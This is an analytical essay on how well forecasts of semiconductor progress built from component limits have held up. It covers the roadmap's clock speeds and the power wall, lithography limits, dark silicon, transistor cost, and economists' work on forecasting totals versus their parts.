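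In 2004, the year of the cancellation, the roadmap forecast 4.0 gigahertz and chips reached 3.8. Anyone who checked its accuracy then would have found that it had worked for three years, and would have seen no obvious reason for it to fail in the fourth.

### What the engineers wrote about heat

Sebastian Nickel later compared the roadmap's editions and wrote to people in the industry to ask whether they had foreseen the stall. He found that engineers knew about the physical problems long before they became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around them. The editions up to 2005 were still far too optimistic about both frequency and supply voltage, and the 2007 edition sharply corrected both. He was puzzled that the roadmap did not list a limit on total power as a reason for slower clock growth until 2007. Individual warnings appeared earlier, in the 1974 scaling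 paper, a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi on thresholds that don't scale, and circuit-design textbooks of the 1990s.

The roadmap texts support most of this, but heat appears in them earlier than the 2007 date suggests. The 2001 edition gives three reasons for slower clock growth, all of them limits on pipelining rather than heat. But a few paragraphs later in the same ITRS chapter, in a passage on power management, the engineers wrote that affordable packages couldn't keep supporting the historical combination of high voltages and rapidly rising frequencies. They projected that processors that continued existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by the end of the roadmap.

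Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002) repeated the warning in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, an article for a general computing readership, and put the excess at more than 25-fold. Their table gives the clock frequencies, up to 28.75 gigahertz, and the allowed power for each year. They also list power among five challenges that cut across the whole industry.

By the 2005 ITRS chapter, the list had grown to four reasons, one of which was heat: "thermal envelopes imposed by affordable packaging discourage very deep pipelining". This qualifies Nickel's point but doesn't refute it. The engineers treated heat as an argument against shorter pipeline stages, a driver they already expected to stall, but not yet as a limit on the frequency of a processor whose pipeline stayed the same.

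In other respects the 2005 edition became less accurate. Intel had cancelled its 4 gigahertz chip the year before, yet the Design group cited advances in circuits and architecture to lower the minimum clock cycle from 16 FO4 delays to 12, which raises the attainable frequency by a third. The 2002 IBM study had already found an optimum of about 18 delays when it accounted for power, and designers soon moved toward that figure.

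The projected power excess also shrank, from more than 20-fold for 2016 in the 2001 edition to nearly fourfold for 2020 in the 2005 edition. The 2001 edition had estimated that packages with forced-air cooling could remove 50 watts per square centimetre by 2016, while the 2005 edition put the packaging limit at 200. Raising the cooling limit fourfold would by itself reduce a 20-fold excess to fivefold. The two estimates may not refer to the same kind of package, and other assumptions changed too, but most of the improvement probably came from assuming better cooling rather than more efficient processors.

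### The supply voltage that was supposed to fall

The roadmap was too optimistic about supply voltage as well as clock frequency. Its 2001 edition projected that high-performance processors would run at 1.1 volts in 2001, 0.9 in 2005, 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. A chip that stays at 1.1 volts uses about two and a half times the switching power of the same chip at 0.7.

Extrapolating the historical trend in voltage would have given a more cautious forecast than the experts' roadmap. Voltage had fallen by 15% per generation, and at that rate it would have reached 0.8 volts in 2007 and 0.49 volts in 2016. The roadmap assumed a fall of 20% per generation, faster than the industry had managed while the scaling rules still roughly held.

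The threshold voltage also had to fall. Kahng gives projected values for processors of 0.19 volts in 2001, 0.05 in 2007 and 0.003 in 2016. A transistor with a threshold of 0.003 volts barely turns off. The same slide projects that the leakage current of a switched-off transistor would rise a hundredfold by 2007 and a thousandfold by 2016. So the tables included the exponential growth in leakage that ended the fall in voltage, and showed it as a consequence of the required speed.

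The engineers expected a new insulating material to help. They thought low-power chips would need it by about 2005 and fast processors would follow in 2007 or later. This was a good forecast, since manufacturers changed the insulator in 2007. But a better insulator mainly stops current from leaking through the transistor's control terminal, and does little about the current that flows through a switched-off transistor with a low threshold voltage.

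### The roadmap's own figures didn't fit together

A reader in 2002 could have checked whether the projected clock speed fit within the allowed power. By the formula in the first section, switching power is proportional to transistors × capacitance × voltage² × frequency. The 2001 edition holds chip area constant and doubles the transistor count each generation. The table below gives each quantity relative to 2001, assuming capacitance per transistor shrinks in line with feature size.

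| Quantity relative to 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Voltage² | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Clock frequency | 2.4 | 4.0 | 17 |
| Switching power (product of the above) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Allowed power | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Switching power / allowed power | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Clock that fits the allowed power | 1.8 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 5.2 GHz |

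Switching power alone is already more than twice the allowance in 2004 and 5.5 times the allowance by 2016. The engineers' own figure for 2016 is more than 20 times, and leakage is the most likely source of most of the difference.

The last row shows a forecast that the roadmap didn't make, in which frequency within the power limit rises from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 5.2 in 2016, just under 8% a year. In 2007 the Design group adopted nearly the same rate.

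The match deserves only limited weight. For 2004 the calculation gives 1.8 gigahertz, less than half of what Intel was selling. The formula assumes that a 2001 processor used its full allowance and that designers would find no further power savings. It also uses voltages that were too low. Holding voltage at 1.1 volts lowers the frequency that fits the allowance in 2007 to 1.2 gigahertz, so the errors partly cancel.

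The check is poor at predicting the clock speed in a given year, but it works well as a test of whether the industry's projections were consistent. Four rows of one industry table could not all come true, so the projected clock speed, the number of active transistors or the limit on power had to change. A forecaster could have known this in 2002 from the roadmap alone.

### The correction of 2007

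In the 2007 edition, the Design group added maximum power to its reasons for slower clock growth. Processor power had levelled off at about 120 watts because of the cost of packages and cooling and the effect of heat on reliability. The 2001 edition had allowed 190 watts for 2007. With power flat, the new model started at 4.7 gigahertz in 2007, 30% below the earlier projection, and capped frequency growth at a factor of 1.25 per generation, or about 8% a year.

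The roadmap's device engineers kept their target for transistor speed at about 17% a year. The 2005 edition had projected that clocks would rise as fast as transistors, but the Design group now expected chip designers to use only about half of the gain in transistor speed, measured on a log scale. This was the first edition in which power directly limited the clock figures, and it came about three years after the Pentium chip was cancelled.

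Even the corrected rate of 8% a year was too high. The 2011 edition cut it to about 4%, though its engineers also changed how they measured the clock, so the two rates may not be strictly comparable. The forecast had now been roughly halved twice, from 17% to 8% to 4%, so the engineers were probably holding on to the old trend for too long.

### Were the numbers forecasts at all?

The obvious defence of the roadmap is that its numbers were targets. It was meant to show suppliers and researchers what the industry would need to stay on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, rather than to predict whether the industry would succeed. The ITRS summary describes the tables as drawn up "in the spirit of a challenge". It also acknowledges that the committee deliberately biased the overall figures by basing them partly on the economic need to keep up the historical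 rate of progress, to offset working groups that tended to become conservative about their own technologies. Kahng lists "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the project's standing tensions.

Nickel asked people in the industry whether the 2007 revisions showed that the earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or only how ambitious the targets had been before engineers had to give them up. Most of those who answered kept to the technical causes. Only Robert Dennard, who was lead author on the 1974 scaling paper, addressed the question itself. He wrote that he couldn't comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". He added that Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

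Dennard's answer is about what a company should do, which can differ from what it should believe. A supplier that prepares for faster chips and doesn't get them loses some research money, but one that prepares for a stall that doesn't come may lose its place in the industry. So a supplier can sensibly plan for a clock speed it thinks unlikely, and a table written for suppliers may reasonably err on the high side.

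The defence explains why the numbers were too high, but it only partly excuses them. The foreword to the same ITRS summary describes a document that "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry" over 15 years. It also calls the tables "current best estimates" of when a technology will arrive, and lists among its aims identifying the barriers and when the industry will probably reach them. By that standard, missing the barrier to clock speed was a forecasting failure.

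The clock row also reflected physical limits as well as targets. When the Design group concluded that pipelining was near its limit, it lowered the projected growth, although the market still wanted a doubling. The group could have used the power limit in the same set of tables in the same way.

Forecasters who use such a table should therefore discount the values that its makers had a reason to set high, such as speed and voltage, and put more trust in those set as constraints. The 2001 edition's power allowance for 2007 was too high by a factor of 1.6, but an accurate figure would only have strengthened the warning.

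### Why the power limit stayed out of the clock figures

In a later description of the Design group's work, Kahng lists both maximum clock frequency and total chip power among the figures that group was responsible for. Poor communication between separate clock and heat specialists therefore doesn't explain the error in the forecasts.

The order of the calculation explains more, because no step adjusted the clock to fit the power limit. According to the 2001 ITRS chapter, the roadmap's engineers had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistors, which led to large leakage currents and extremely thin insulators. The desired clock determined the transistor design, which in turn determined the power, and others were left to close the gap between that power and the limit. Kahng lists this gap as a 25-fold improvement in power management needed by 2016.

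For small devices, the engineers did start from a power limit and work out what the chip could contain. The roadmap included a model chip for a battery-powered handheld organiser, with a fixed budget of 0.1 watts. Allan and colleagues report that this budget could not power all the logic that would fit on the chip, so memory, which uses less power, took up a growing share of the area and would dominate it by 2016. Kahng remarked that the power problem would reach these chips before it reached large processors. The 2001 roadmap therefore already contained a method for working out the effects of a power limit, but the engineers used it where the limit was already binding and not where it was a few years away.

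Forecasting each driver separately worked for the drivers that were in the equation. The engineers calculated the limit of pipelining from published circuit data and correctly predicted when it would stop contributing. They also foresaw the move to multiple cores. The 2001 edition assumes several cores per processor from the 130 nanometre generation on, with the number doubling each generation, and the ITRS chapter predicts that marketing would have to shift from frequency to throughput. Intel made that shift only after it had cancelled the 4 gigahertz chip.

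The engineers foresaw the conflict over power but not which driver would slow. In 2001 they wrote that if processors couldn't exceed the power limits of their packages, designers would have to reduce the amount of logic on the chip or how much of it was active. In the same chapter they noted that two slower cores could match one faster core on less power, but they didn't lower the projected clock speed to fit the power limit. Designers did find ways to leave parts of the chip idle, but they kept adding transistors and stopped raising clock speed. Physics required one of these drivers to slow but didn't determine which. That depended on what buyers would pay for and how well programmers could use several cores, and the roadmap projected neither.

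## How have other forecasts from component limits turned out?

Engineers have predicted limits for many parts of chip technology besides clock frequency. They usually predict both that a driver will stop improving and that chips as a whole will then stop improving too. These two predictions should be scored separately, because a driver can stop improving when predicted while chips as a whole keep improving.

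| Forecast | Made in | Reasoning | Was it right about the driver? | Was it right about the aggregate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light can't print features smaller than 1.4 micrometres | Late 1970s | Shortest usable wavelength and largest usable lens | No, the limit kept falling | No, shrinking continued |
| A "Red Brick Wall" could block shrinking by 2005, or even by 2003 | 1999 and 2001 | No known way to manufacture what the roadmap required | Partly, one important layer stopped thinning in 2003 | No, shrinking continued |
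| The transistor's insulator will be only five atoms thick by 2003 | About 2000 | Past rate of thinning | Yes, to the year | It made no claim |
| Factory costs can't keep rising at the old rate until 2016 | 2001 | Affordability | Roughly, transistor cost left its trend by 2012 | It made no claim |
| Processors will become at most 8 times as fast over five generations, not 32 times | 2011 | Combined models of transistors, cores and software | Partly, core counts grew more than expected | Roughly |

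These cases aren't a random sample, because a predicted limit that fails to arrive makes a better story than one that arrives as expected. A success rate calculated from the table would therefore mean little, and it is more useful to look at why each forecast was right or wrong.

### The Red Brick Wall

The 1999 edition of the chip industry's roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, used red to mark targets that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing. The red cells clustered around the 100 nanometre generation, and the engineers warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition moved that date up to as early as 2003.

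The date moved mainly because the aggregate trend had accelerated. Manufacturers were shrinking their chips faster than planned, so they would reach the same obstacles sooner. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 2005 target for the thickness of the transistor's insulating layer went from the equivalent of 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres in the 1999 edition to 0.8 to 1.3 in the 2001 edition.

Chip features kept shrinking. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) stuck to the earlier timetable and forecast that production of 90 nanometre memory chips would start from early 2004. Intel's processors reached the company's 90 nanometre generation in 2003 and its 45 nanometre generation in 2007.

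But ITRS warned only that the historical trends might end without real breakthroughs, and some of those breakthroughs then came. The roadmap gave no probability that they would fail to come. Its engineers also said they did not mean to identify the solutions the industry would most likely adopt. The red cells were therefore a poor basis for forecasting the end of the trends, because they listed obstacles and deliberately left out most of the ways around them.

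### The insulator that ran out of atoms

One of the obstacles appeared when predicted. A layer of silicon dioxide separated each transistor's gate, which controls the current, from the channel that carries it. Manufacturers had to make this layer thinner with each generation so that the gate could still control the smaller channel.

In Bell Labs slides, Muller, Baumann and colleagues gave the thickness of a transistor's gate insulator as 15 silicon atoms in 1997 and projected five for 2003 if manufacturers still used silicon dioxide, a reduction of about 17% a year. At least two of the five would lie at the layer's surfaces, where the material doesn't behave like ordinary silicon dioxide. From its measurements, the team estimated that the thinnest usable layer was about four atoms thick. At the same pace, manufacturers would have reached that limit a little over a year after 2003.

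Intel had thinned the insulating layer under its transistor gates to five atoms, or 1.2 nanometres, by the 90 nanometre generation of 2003, and made it no thinner in the next generation (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007, *The High-k Solution*). Electrons had begun to tunnel through the layer in chips made in 2001, and by 2003 this leakage was about 100 times as strong.

Chipmakers got past this limit by changing the insulator's material. A gate controls the channel through its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, or k, and inversely proportional to its thickness. According to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors*, the new insulator was probably a derivative of hafnium oxide with a k six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. A layer of this material can be six to eight times as thick with the same capacitance,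 and the added thickness lets far fewer electrons tunnel through.

Nobody could have counted on this solution when the limit first became apparent. Chip makers started looking for a replacement in the mid-1990s, but *The End of the Roadmap for Silicon Dioxide* (1999), another Bell Labs publication, reported that nobody had yet identified a suitable one. For the first two years, every material that Intel's team tried would trap electric charge and behave differently each time it switched. The team solved this by building the layer one sheet of atoms at a time. The resulting transistors needed too much voltage and switched slowly until the engineers also replaced the silicon gate with metal.

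Intel's team built its first good transistors of this kind in mid-2003, the year the old layer reached its limit. A memory chip with a billion transistors followed in January 2006, and volume production started in the second half of 2007. By then the old driver had been stalled for about four years, but transistor counts had stayed on trend.

This history shows that forecasters can track progress on a replacement as well as the limit itself. In 1999, a forecaster would have found a limit about four years away and no replacement. By the end of 2003, Intel was publicly presenting the new insulator and metal gate as its solution, and the remaining question was how long it would take to manufacture them reliably.

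### Why optical lithography kept outliving its limits

Optical lithography prints circuit patterns by shining light through a template (the mask) onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist). From 1977 on, experts predicted that X-rays or electron beams would soon replace light because their wavelengths are much shorter. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994, published in *Research Policy* in 1995), Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why these predictions kept failing.

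The experts based their predictions on a standard formula of optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ summarises the quality of the lens, the resist and the rest of the process. In the late 1970s, experts thought the shortest practical wavelength was about 0.24 micrometres, k₁ was 1.0 and the aperture couldn't exceed about 0.167. These values give a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

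The formula was correct, but the values of k₁ and the aperture described the practice of the time. The aperture limit came partly from a second formula:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface over which the image stays sharp, shrinks quickly as the lens gets larger. Chip makers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1.0, dividing the second formula by the first gives 0.5 / aperture = 3, so the aperture can be at most 0.167. The apparent optical limit therefore came partly from the chip makers' own requirement.

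Chip makers later learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature. With that depth, the same calculation allows an aperture of 0.5. The table shows how this change and better processes lowered the limit at a fixed wavelength of 0.24 micrometres.

| Assumptions | Aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lens, smaller depth of focus | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
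| The same lens with a typical factory process of the early 1990s | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The same lens with the best laboratory process | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The limit fell sixfold without any change in wavelength. The larger aperture contributed a factor of three and better processes a factor of two.

Henderson attributes the failed forecasts to unexpected progress in components (the lenses), in the abilities of users (the chip makers) and in complementary technologies (the resists and masks). Until 1980 the dominant machines used mirrors, which are hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Then machines with glass lenses took over, and Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. Chip makers also learned to manage with less depth of focus.

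The same dependence on other technologies held back the alternatives to optical lithography. Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* calls it a "classic error" to view lithography as a single tool when it is a system of components. X-ray machines needed fragile masks of the same size as the finished circuit, while optical masks could be five times larger. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 a successful one would have had to print features of about 0.1. Electron beams were also held back because they draw a pattern point by point, so a chip with more transistors takes longer to write.

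Resolution alone was a poor guide to which lithography method chip makers would use. Pease notes that researchers had made a 10 nanometre feature with an electron beam by about 1963. Chip makers spent many millions of dollars on electron-beam and X-ray programmes in the 1970s and 1980s but kept using optical lithography.

In 1994, experts again predicted the end of optical lithography too early. Henderson reports that they put its limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected another technology to replace it in leading chips within three to four years. Chip makers were still using it for the 45 nanometre generation in 2007, and they brought its successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), into volume production only in 2019. EUV uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and its developers originally intended it for the 65 nanometre generation.

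Henderson concludes that a forecast of a technology's limits based only on the technology's own logic is likely to be fundamentally misleading. This is too strong as a general rule, because she chose a technology known for its unexpectedly long life, and other limits have held. For example, the leakage that stopped supply voltage from falling depends on temperature, and no supplier could change that. Her study supports the narrower rule that forecasters should check whether each number in a calculated limit is a constant of nature or a description of what suppliers and customers currently do.

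### A forecast that combined the components

Most forecasts from component limits consider only one component. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues combined models of several components to estimate how much faster whole processors could become. By then, manufacturers were using extra transistors mainly to add cores, and the team asked how long this could keep raising performance.

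*Dark silicon* is the part of a chip that must stay off to keep the chip within its power limit. It arose because voltage stopped falling as fast as transistors shrank. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, reports that transistor counts had grown tenfold in a decade while supply voltage fell by only 30%. If the chip's area and clock frequency stay the same, and each transistor's capacitance shrinks in proportion to its length, to about 0.32 of its old value, then switching power rises by a factor of 10 × 0.32 × 0.7², or about 1.5. With an unchanged power limit, only about two thirds of the chip can run at once. If voltage had also shrunk in proportion to length, switching power would have fallen by two thirds and the whole chip could have run.

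Esmaeilzadeh's team went further, using three models in sequence:

1. A transistor model gave the area, power and speed of transistors for five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. The team ran it once with the roadmap's projections and once with more conservative ones.
2. A core model used measurements of existing Intel and AMD processors to find the least area and power that a core needs for a given speed.
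3. A chip model filled a chip of fixed area and fixed power with cores, and searched for the best design for each of a set of highly parallel programs. It included memory delays and the part of each program that only one core can run.

Unlike the roadmap's clock projections, this calculation included the power limit from the start. It gave an average speed-up over five generations of 7.9 with the roadmap's optimistic transistors and 3.7 with the conservative ones. Doubling performance every generation would have given 32, so the optimistic forecast falls short by a factor of about four. The team describes the gap as 24-fold, but 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, not their ratio.

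The share of the chip that had to stay dark was less certain. The 2011 paper puts it at 25% for the 22 nanometre generation and more than 70% for 8 nanometres, while the team later estimated up to 50% for 8 nanometres. The optimistic speed-up was 7.9 times in both versions, but the end date moved from 2024 to 2018, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose whether to measure growth per generation or per year.

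On the faster timetable, performance doubles every 3.4 years in the optimistic forecast and every 5.3 years in the conservative one. AMD's breakdown of its own gains in the decade to 2019 allows a rough comparison. If its performance doubled about every 2.5 years, leaving out the shares that AMD attributed to larger chips, higher power and better compilers gives a doubling every 3.5 years. Also leaving out better processor architecture gives a doubling every 4.5 years. Both results lie between the team's two forecasts. The match is only approximate, because AMD's percentages are its own estimates and its benchmarks differ from the team's programs, but a forecast of continued doubling every two years would have been much further off.

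The claim in the paper's title, that multicore scaling would end, has held up less well. AMD's newest Epyc server processor again runs more threads than its predecessor. Server makers kept adding threads partly by increasing chip area and power, which the study had held constant. They had enough customers with parallel work to make this worthwhile. Hennessey (2020), however, agrees with the title, dating the multicore era from 2005 to 2017 and writing that the end of Dennard scaling also ends multicore scaling.

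Manufacturers never aimed to leave half a chip dark, and they found other uses for the area. Gwennap (2021), in *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*, finds that the big advances of the 2010s came in specialised accelerators for graphics, networking and neural networks. A specialised circuit does one kind of task with far less energy, so the same power budget yields more work. The paper's model included graphics-style chips, but no circuits designed for a single kind of task.

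### Which driver broke after clock frequency?

Transistor cost was the next trend to break. Gwennap dates the break to 2012, when the cost began to fall more slowly than Gordon Moore had predicted. By 2021 it was hardly falling, because wafer prices had risen sharply. Gains in transistor density slowed a few years after 2012, and the newest generations brought little benefit.

These two breaks are connected, because cost per transistor has two drivers of its own:

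cost per transistor = cost per unit of area / transistors per unit of area

Intel's published cost curves suggest that the cost per unit area rose by about 15% per generation after 130 nanometres, and by 30% to 35% after 22 nanometres. The first two rows of the table combine these rates with a doubling of density, and the last two assume slower density growth.

| Rise in cost per area | Rise in density | Change in cost per transistor |
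|---|---|---|
| × 1.15 | × 2 | −42% |
| × 1.33 | × 2 | −34% |
| × 1.33 | × 1.5 | −11% |
| × 1.33 | × 1.33 | none |

The first row is close to the historical trend. ITRS had counted on the cost of each function falling by about 25% a year, or 44% over a two-year generation. The faster rise in area cost weakens the trend only moderately, and most of the weakening comes when density growth slows as well.

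Much of the extra cost came from the technique that had kept optical lithography usable. When the lines on a chip became too fine to print at once, manufacturers split the pattern across two or more masks and printed it in several passes, each of which added steps and expense. Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law is Dead* attributes the slowdown to the economics of lithography and describes Moore's law as on life support since manufacturers had to start printing patterns twice.

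The warnings about optical lithography were therefore only partly wrong. Engineers got past the predicted limit on feature size, but doing so worsened another driver, cost per transistor. A forecaster who tracked only feature size would have concluded that the warnings were wrong again.

Progress in memory also slowed, in some cases earlier. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber collected several of these trends in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. The capacity of DRAM chips, which serve as a computer's main memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades (59% a year). From 1998 it doubled every two years (41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (19% a year). The cost of SRAM, the faster memory used for caches on the processor chip, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

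The SRAM cells on processor chips have also shrunk more slowly than the logic around them. In the 2010s, the area of a cell shrank by about 35% every two years, while the density of logic transistors nearly doubled. At these rates, memory density grows about ninefold in a decade and logic density roughly 30-fold. Memory cells on the 3 nanometre processes of TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, were hardly smaller than on its 5 nanometre process. Its 2 nanometre process, in production since late 2025, brought only a modest further gain. Processor performance has long depended on larger SRAM caches to compensate for slow main memory, and this stall makes it harder to keep enlarging them.

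The break in density is harder to date than the others. Logic density kept nearly doubling in the 2010s, which seems to conflict with Gwennap's account of a slowdown a few years after 2012. This may be partly because processors contain a lot of memory, so the density of a whole chip can grow more slowly while its logic stays on trend. As with clock frequency, the date of the break depends on which data series is used.

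The 2001 roadmap warned that most people in the industry found it difficult to imagine affording the historical rise in equipment and factory costs for another 15 years. Transistor cost departed from its trend after about 11 years. Although the industry had hundreds of experts and figures for nearly every driver, the roadmap did not rank the drivers by which would break first. It sorted the main challenges by whether they were due by 2007 or later, and by whether they concerned performance or cost, but did not estimate how much each would slow overall progress.

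### Does the aggregate outlive its parts?

Defenders of the aggregate trend accept that every technology reaches a limit, but they argue that this matters little because companies move to a new technology when the old one begins to slow. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing rapidly at first and then leveling off, and a series of these curves can add up to steady exponential growth. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view. Muehlhauser and Rieber cite his chart of calculations per second per $1,000, which shows exponential growth from 1900 to 2010, starting decades before the transistor.

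The move from faster clocks to more cores is such a jump. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from extra cores for a task of fixed size, but users with more cores often process more data in the same time. If 5% of the work stays serial and the rest grows in proportion to the number of cores, 64 cores do about 61 times as much work as one in the same time. If the task stays the same size, 64 cores finish it about 15 times faster. This is why supercomputers and large data centres could keep growing after improvements in single processors had slowed.

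There is also direct evidence for the argument. Muehlhauser and Rieber couldn't find the data behind Kurzweil's chart, so they assembled their own series on computations per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially years after clock speeds stalled, though they thought dark silicon might slow this growth later.

Their main criticism is that readers of Kurzweil and similar authors come away believing that all information technologies grow exponentially all the time. Clock speed, DRAM and SRAM are counterexamples. Hard drives are another, though no study of component limits would have found the cause. Storage costs had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Companies that had planned on the old trend struggled to offer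 their services at the prices they had expected.

A forecast of one driver, clock speed, misled Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), even though he believed in the aggregate trend. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that the book's chart of clock speed used the roadmap's projections for the years up to 2016. Actual clock speeds fell far short of those projections, but this did little harm to Kurzweil's forecast of computations per dollar, because other drivers kept that trend going.

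A trend can also break while growth stays exponential. At 50% a year, roughly the pace before 2004, processor performance rises 58-fold in a decade, while the optimistic dark-silicon forecast of 23% a year gives a factor of 7.9. Both look like straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but someone who planned on the first rate and got the second would overestimate performance by a factor of about seven after ten years. Technology jumping explains why growth resumes after a driver stalls, but it is no reason to expect the old rate.

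TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes researchers looking for ways to print chips beyond EUV, including shorter wavelengths and beams of helium atoms, for which much of the supporting equipment doesn't exist. The newsletter compares this to the earlier search for a successor to optical lithography, in which EUV was the only one of many candidates to succeed. A forecaster can reasonably expect some successor to EUV but have no basis for predicting which technology it will be, when it will arrive or what it will cost.

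Some successors also replace the old driver more fully than others. The hafnium-based insulator did the same job as silicon dioxide in every transistor, so chips could keep shrinking for all their users. Extra cores replaced rising clock speed only for work that can run in parallel. After the break in the mid-2000s, data centres handling millions of separate requests lost little of the growth in performance, while programs that run on one core lost most of it. A driver's own limit can be enough to forecast that it will stop, but forecasting aggregate progress also requires estimating what could replace the driver, how soon, and for which uses.

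## Is a forecast built from parts more accurate than a forecast of the whole?

To estimate how fast processors will be in ten years, a forecaster can predict gate speed, work per cycle, the number of cores and the other drivers separately and multiply the results. They can also extend the curve of overall processor performance. Economists have compared the same two methods for decades on data such as inflation, and forecasting the parts isn't always more accurate.

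The simplest kind of forecast gives the same result whether it is built from the drivers or made for the whole. It assumes that average logarithmic growth over, say, the past twenty years will continue. Logarithmic growth rates add up, so the sum of the drivers' averages equals the average for the aggregate. For Intel's clock frequency up to 2002, smaller transistors contributed a factor of 8 in twelve years and shorter pipeline stages a factor of 7. Extending both for another twelve years gives a further factor of 56, and so does extending their product. Fitting straight lines to the logarithms by least squares also gives the same forecast either way, provided that all the series cover the same years.

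Splitting an aggregate trend into its drivers changes the forecast only if the forecaster treats at least one driver differently from the rest, for instance by capping it at a limit. Any gain in accuracy has to come from knowledge about that driver.

### How errors in the parts combine

Every driver's forecast has an error, and the errors may reinforce or offset each other. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the standard deviations (the typical sizes) of the errors in three drivers' logarithmic growth. The error in the growth of the aggregate then has

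variance = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + 2 × (c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃)

Here c₁₂ is the covariance of the errors in drivers 1 and 2, which equals their correlation times s₁s₂. It is positive if the two drivers tend to beat or fall short of their forecasts together, and negative if one tends to beat its forecast when the other falls short.

Suppose a forecaster expects each of three drivers to grow fourfold in ten years, so the aggregate grows 64-fold. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural logarithmic scale, so it is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The table shows the result if every pair of drivers has the same correlation.

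| Correlation of errors | Sum of the squares | Covariance terms | Standard deviation | Typical error | Likely growth of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.48 | −0.38 | 0.31 | factor of 1.4 | 47 to 87 times |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.69 | factor of 2.0 | 32 to 128 times |
| +0.4 | 0.48 | +0.38 | 0.93 | factor of 2.5 | 25 to 162 times |

Designers sometimes respond to a stalled driver by pushing another harder, as they did when work per cycle levelled off and they raised clock frequency faster. This makes the drivers negatively correlated. A forecaster who treats them as independent overstates the uncertainty, reporting a typical error of a factor of 2 when 1.4 would be right. With a correlation of −0.4, the aggregate is slightly easier to predict than any single driver. Negative correlation is one reason long-run curves of computing performance look so smooth.

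A shared resource has the opposite effect. If a power limit arrives earlier than expected, clock frequency and the number of transistors that can run at once may both fall short of their forecasts. Someone who measured the correlation in the 1990s, when designers still had spare cooling capacity, would probably have found it negative and become too confident just before several trends slowed together.

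Forecasts from parts can also be too pessimistic if the forecaster assumes that a stalled driver will never recover. In the same example, suppose that one of the three drivers stalls after three years. If the stall is permanent, that driver grows only 1.5-fold over the decade and the aggregate grows 24-fold. If a replacement arrives four years after the stall, about as long as chip makers needed to replace the silicon dioxide insulator, and growth resumes at the old rate, the aggregate grows 37-fold. A forecast that treated the stall as permanent would then be a third too low, and a forecast of 64-fold growth that ignored the stall would be nearly three quarters too high.

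### What economists found about totals and their parts

Economists long assumed that more detail gives a better forecast. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, cites Robert Solow, who called the belief in disaggregation, or splitting totals into parts, one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices". Grunfeld and Griliches challenged this belief in 1960 in "Is aggregation necessarily bad?", which offered calculations to show that aggregation need not be bad.

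Their argument depends on how good the equations for the parts are. If each equation is slightly wrong, the mistakes can accumulate when the forecaster adds up the parts, and an equation for the total avoids them. Grunfeld and Griliches proposed choosing between the two approaches by comparing their prediction errors. *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse, 1989) extended this criterion to cases where the errors of the separate equations are correlated. These correlations enter the comparison just as the covariance terms enter the formula above.

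*Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2006) summarises later theoretical results by Helmut Lütkepohl and others. If the forecaster knows the exact process that generates the data, which never happens in practice, combining forecasts of the parts is at least as accurate as forecasting the total from its own past. When the forecaster has to estimate that process from a limited sample, either method can be more accurate. *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables* (Lütkepohl, 2010) surveys further complications that invalidate the theoretical rankings. Bermingham (2011) says economists generally accept that only data can settle the choice between the two methods.

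Estimation error grows quickly with the number of parts. A model that predicts this month's inflation from last month's needs one coefficient besides a constant. If inflation is split into five components and each depends on last month's value of all five, the model needs 25 coefficients besides the constants. Technology forecasters often have only one observation a year, so they can rarely estimate how five drivers affect one another.

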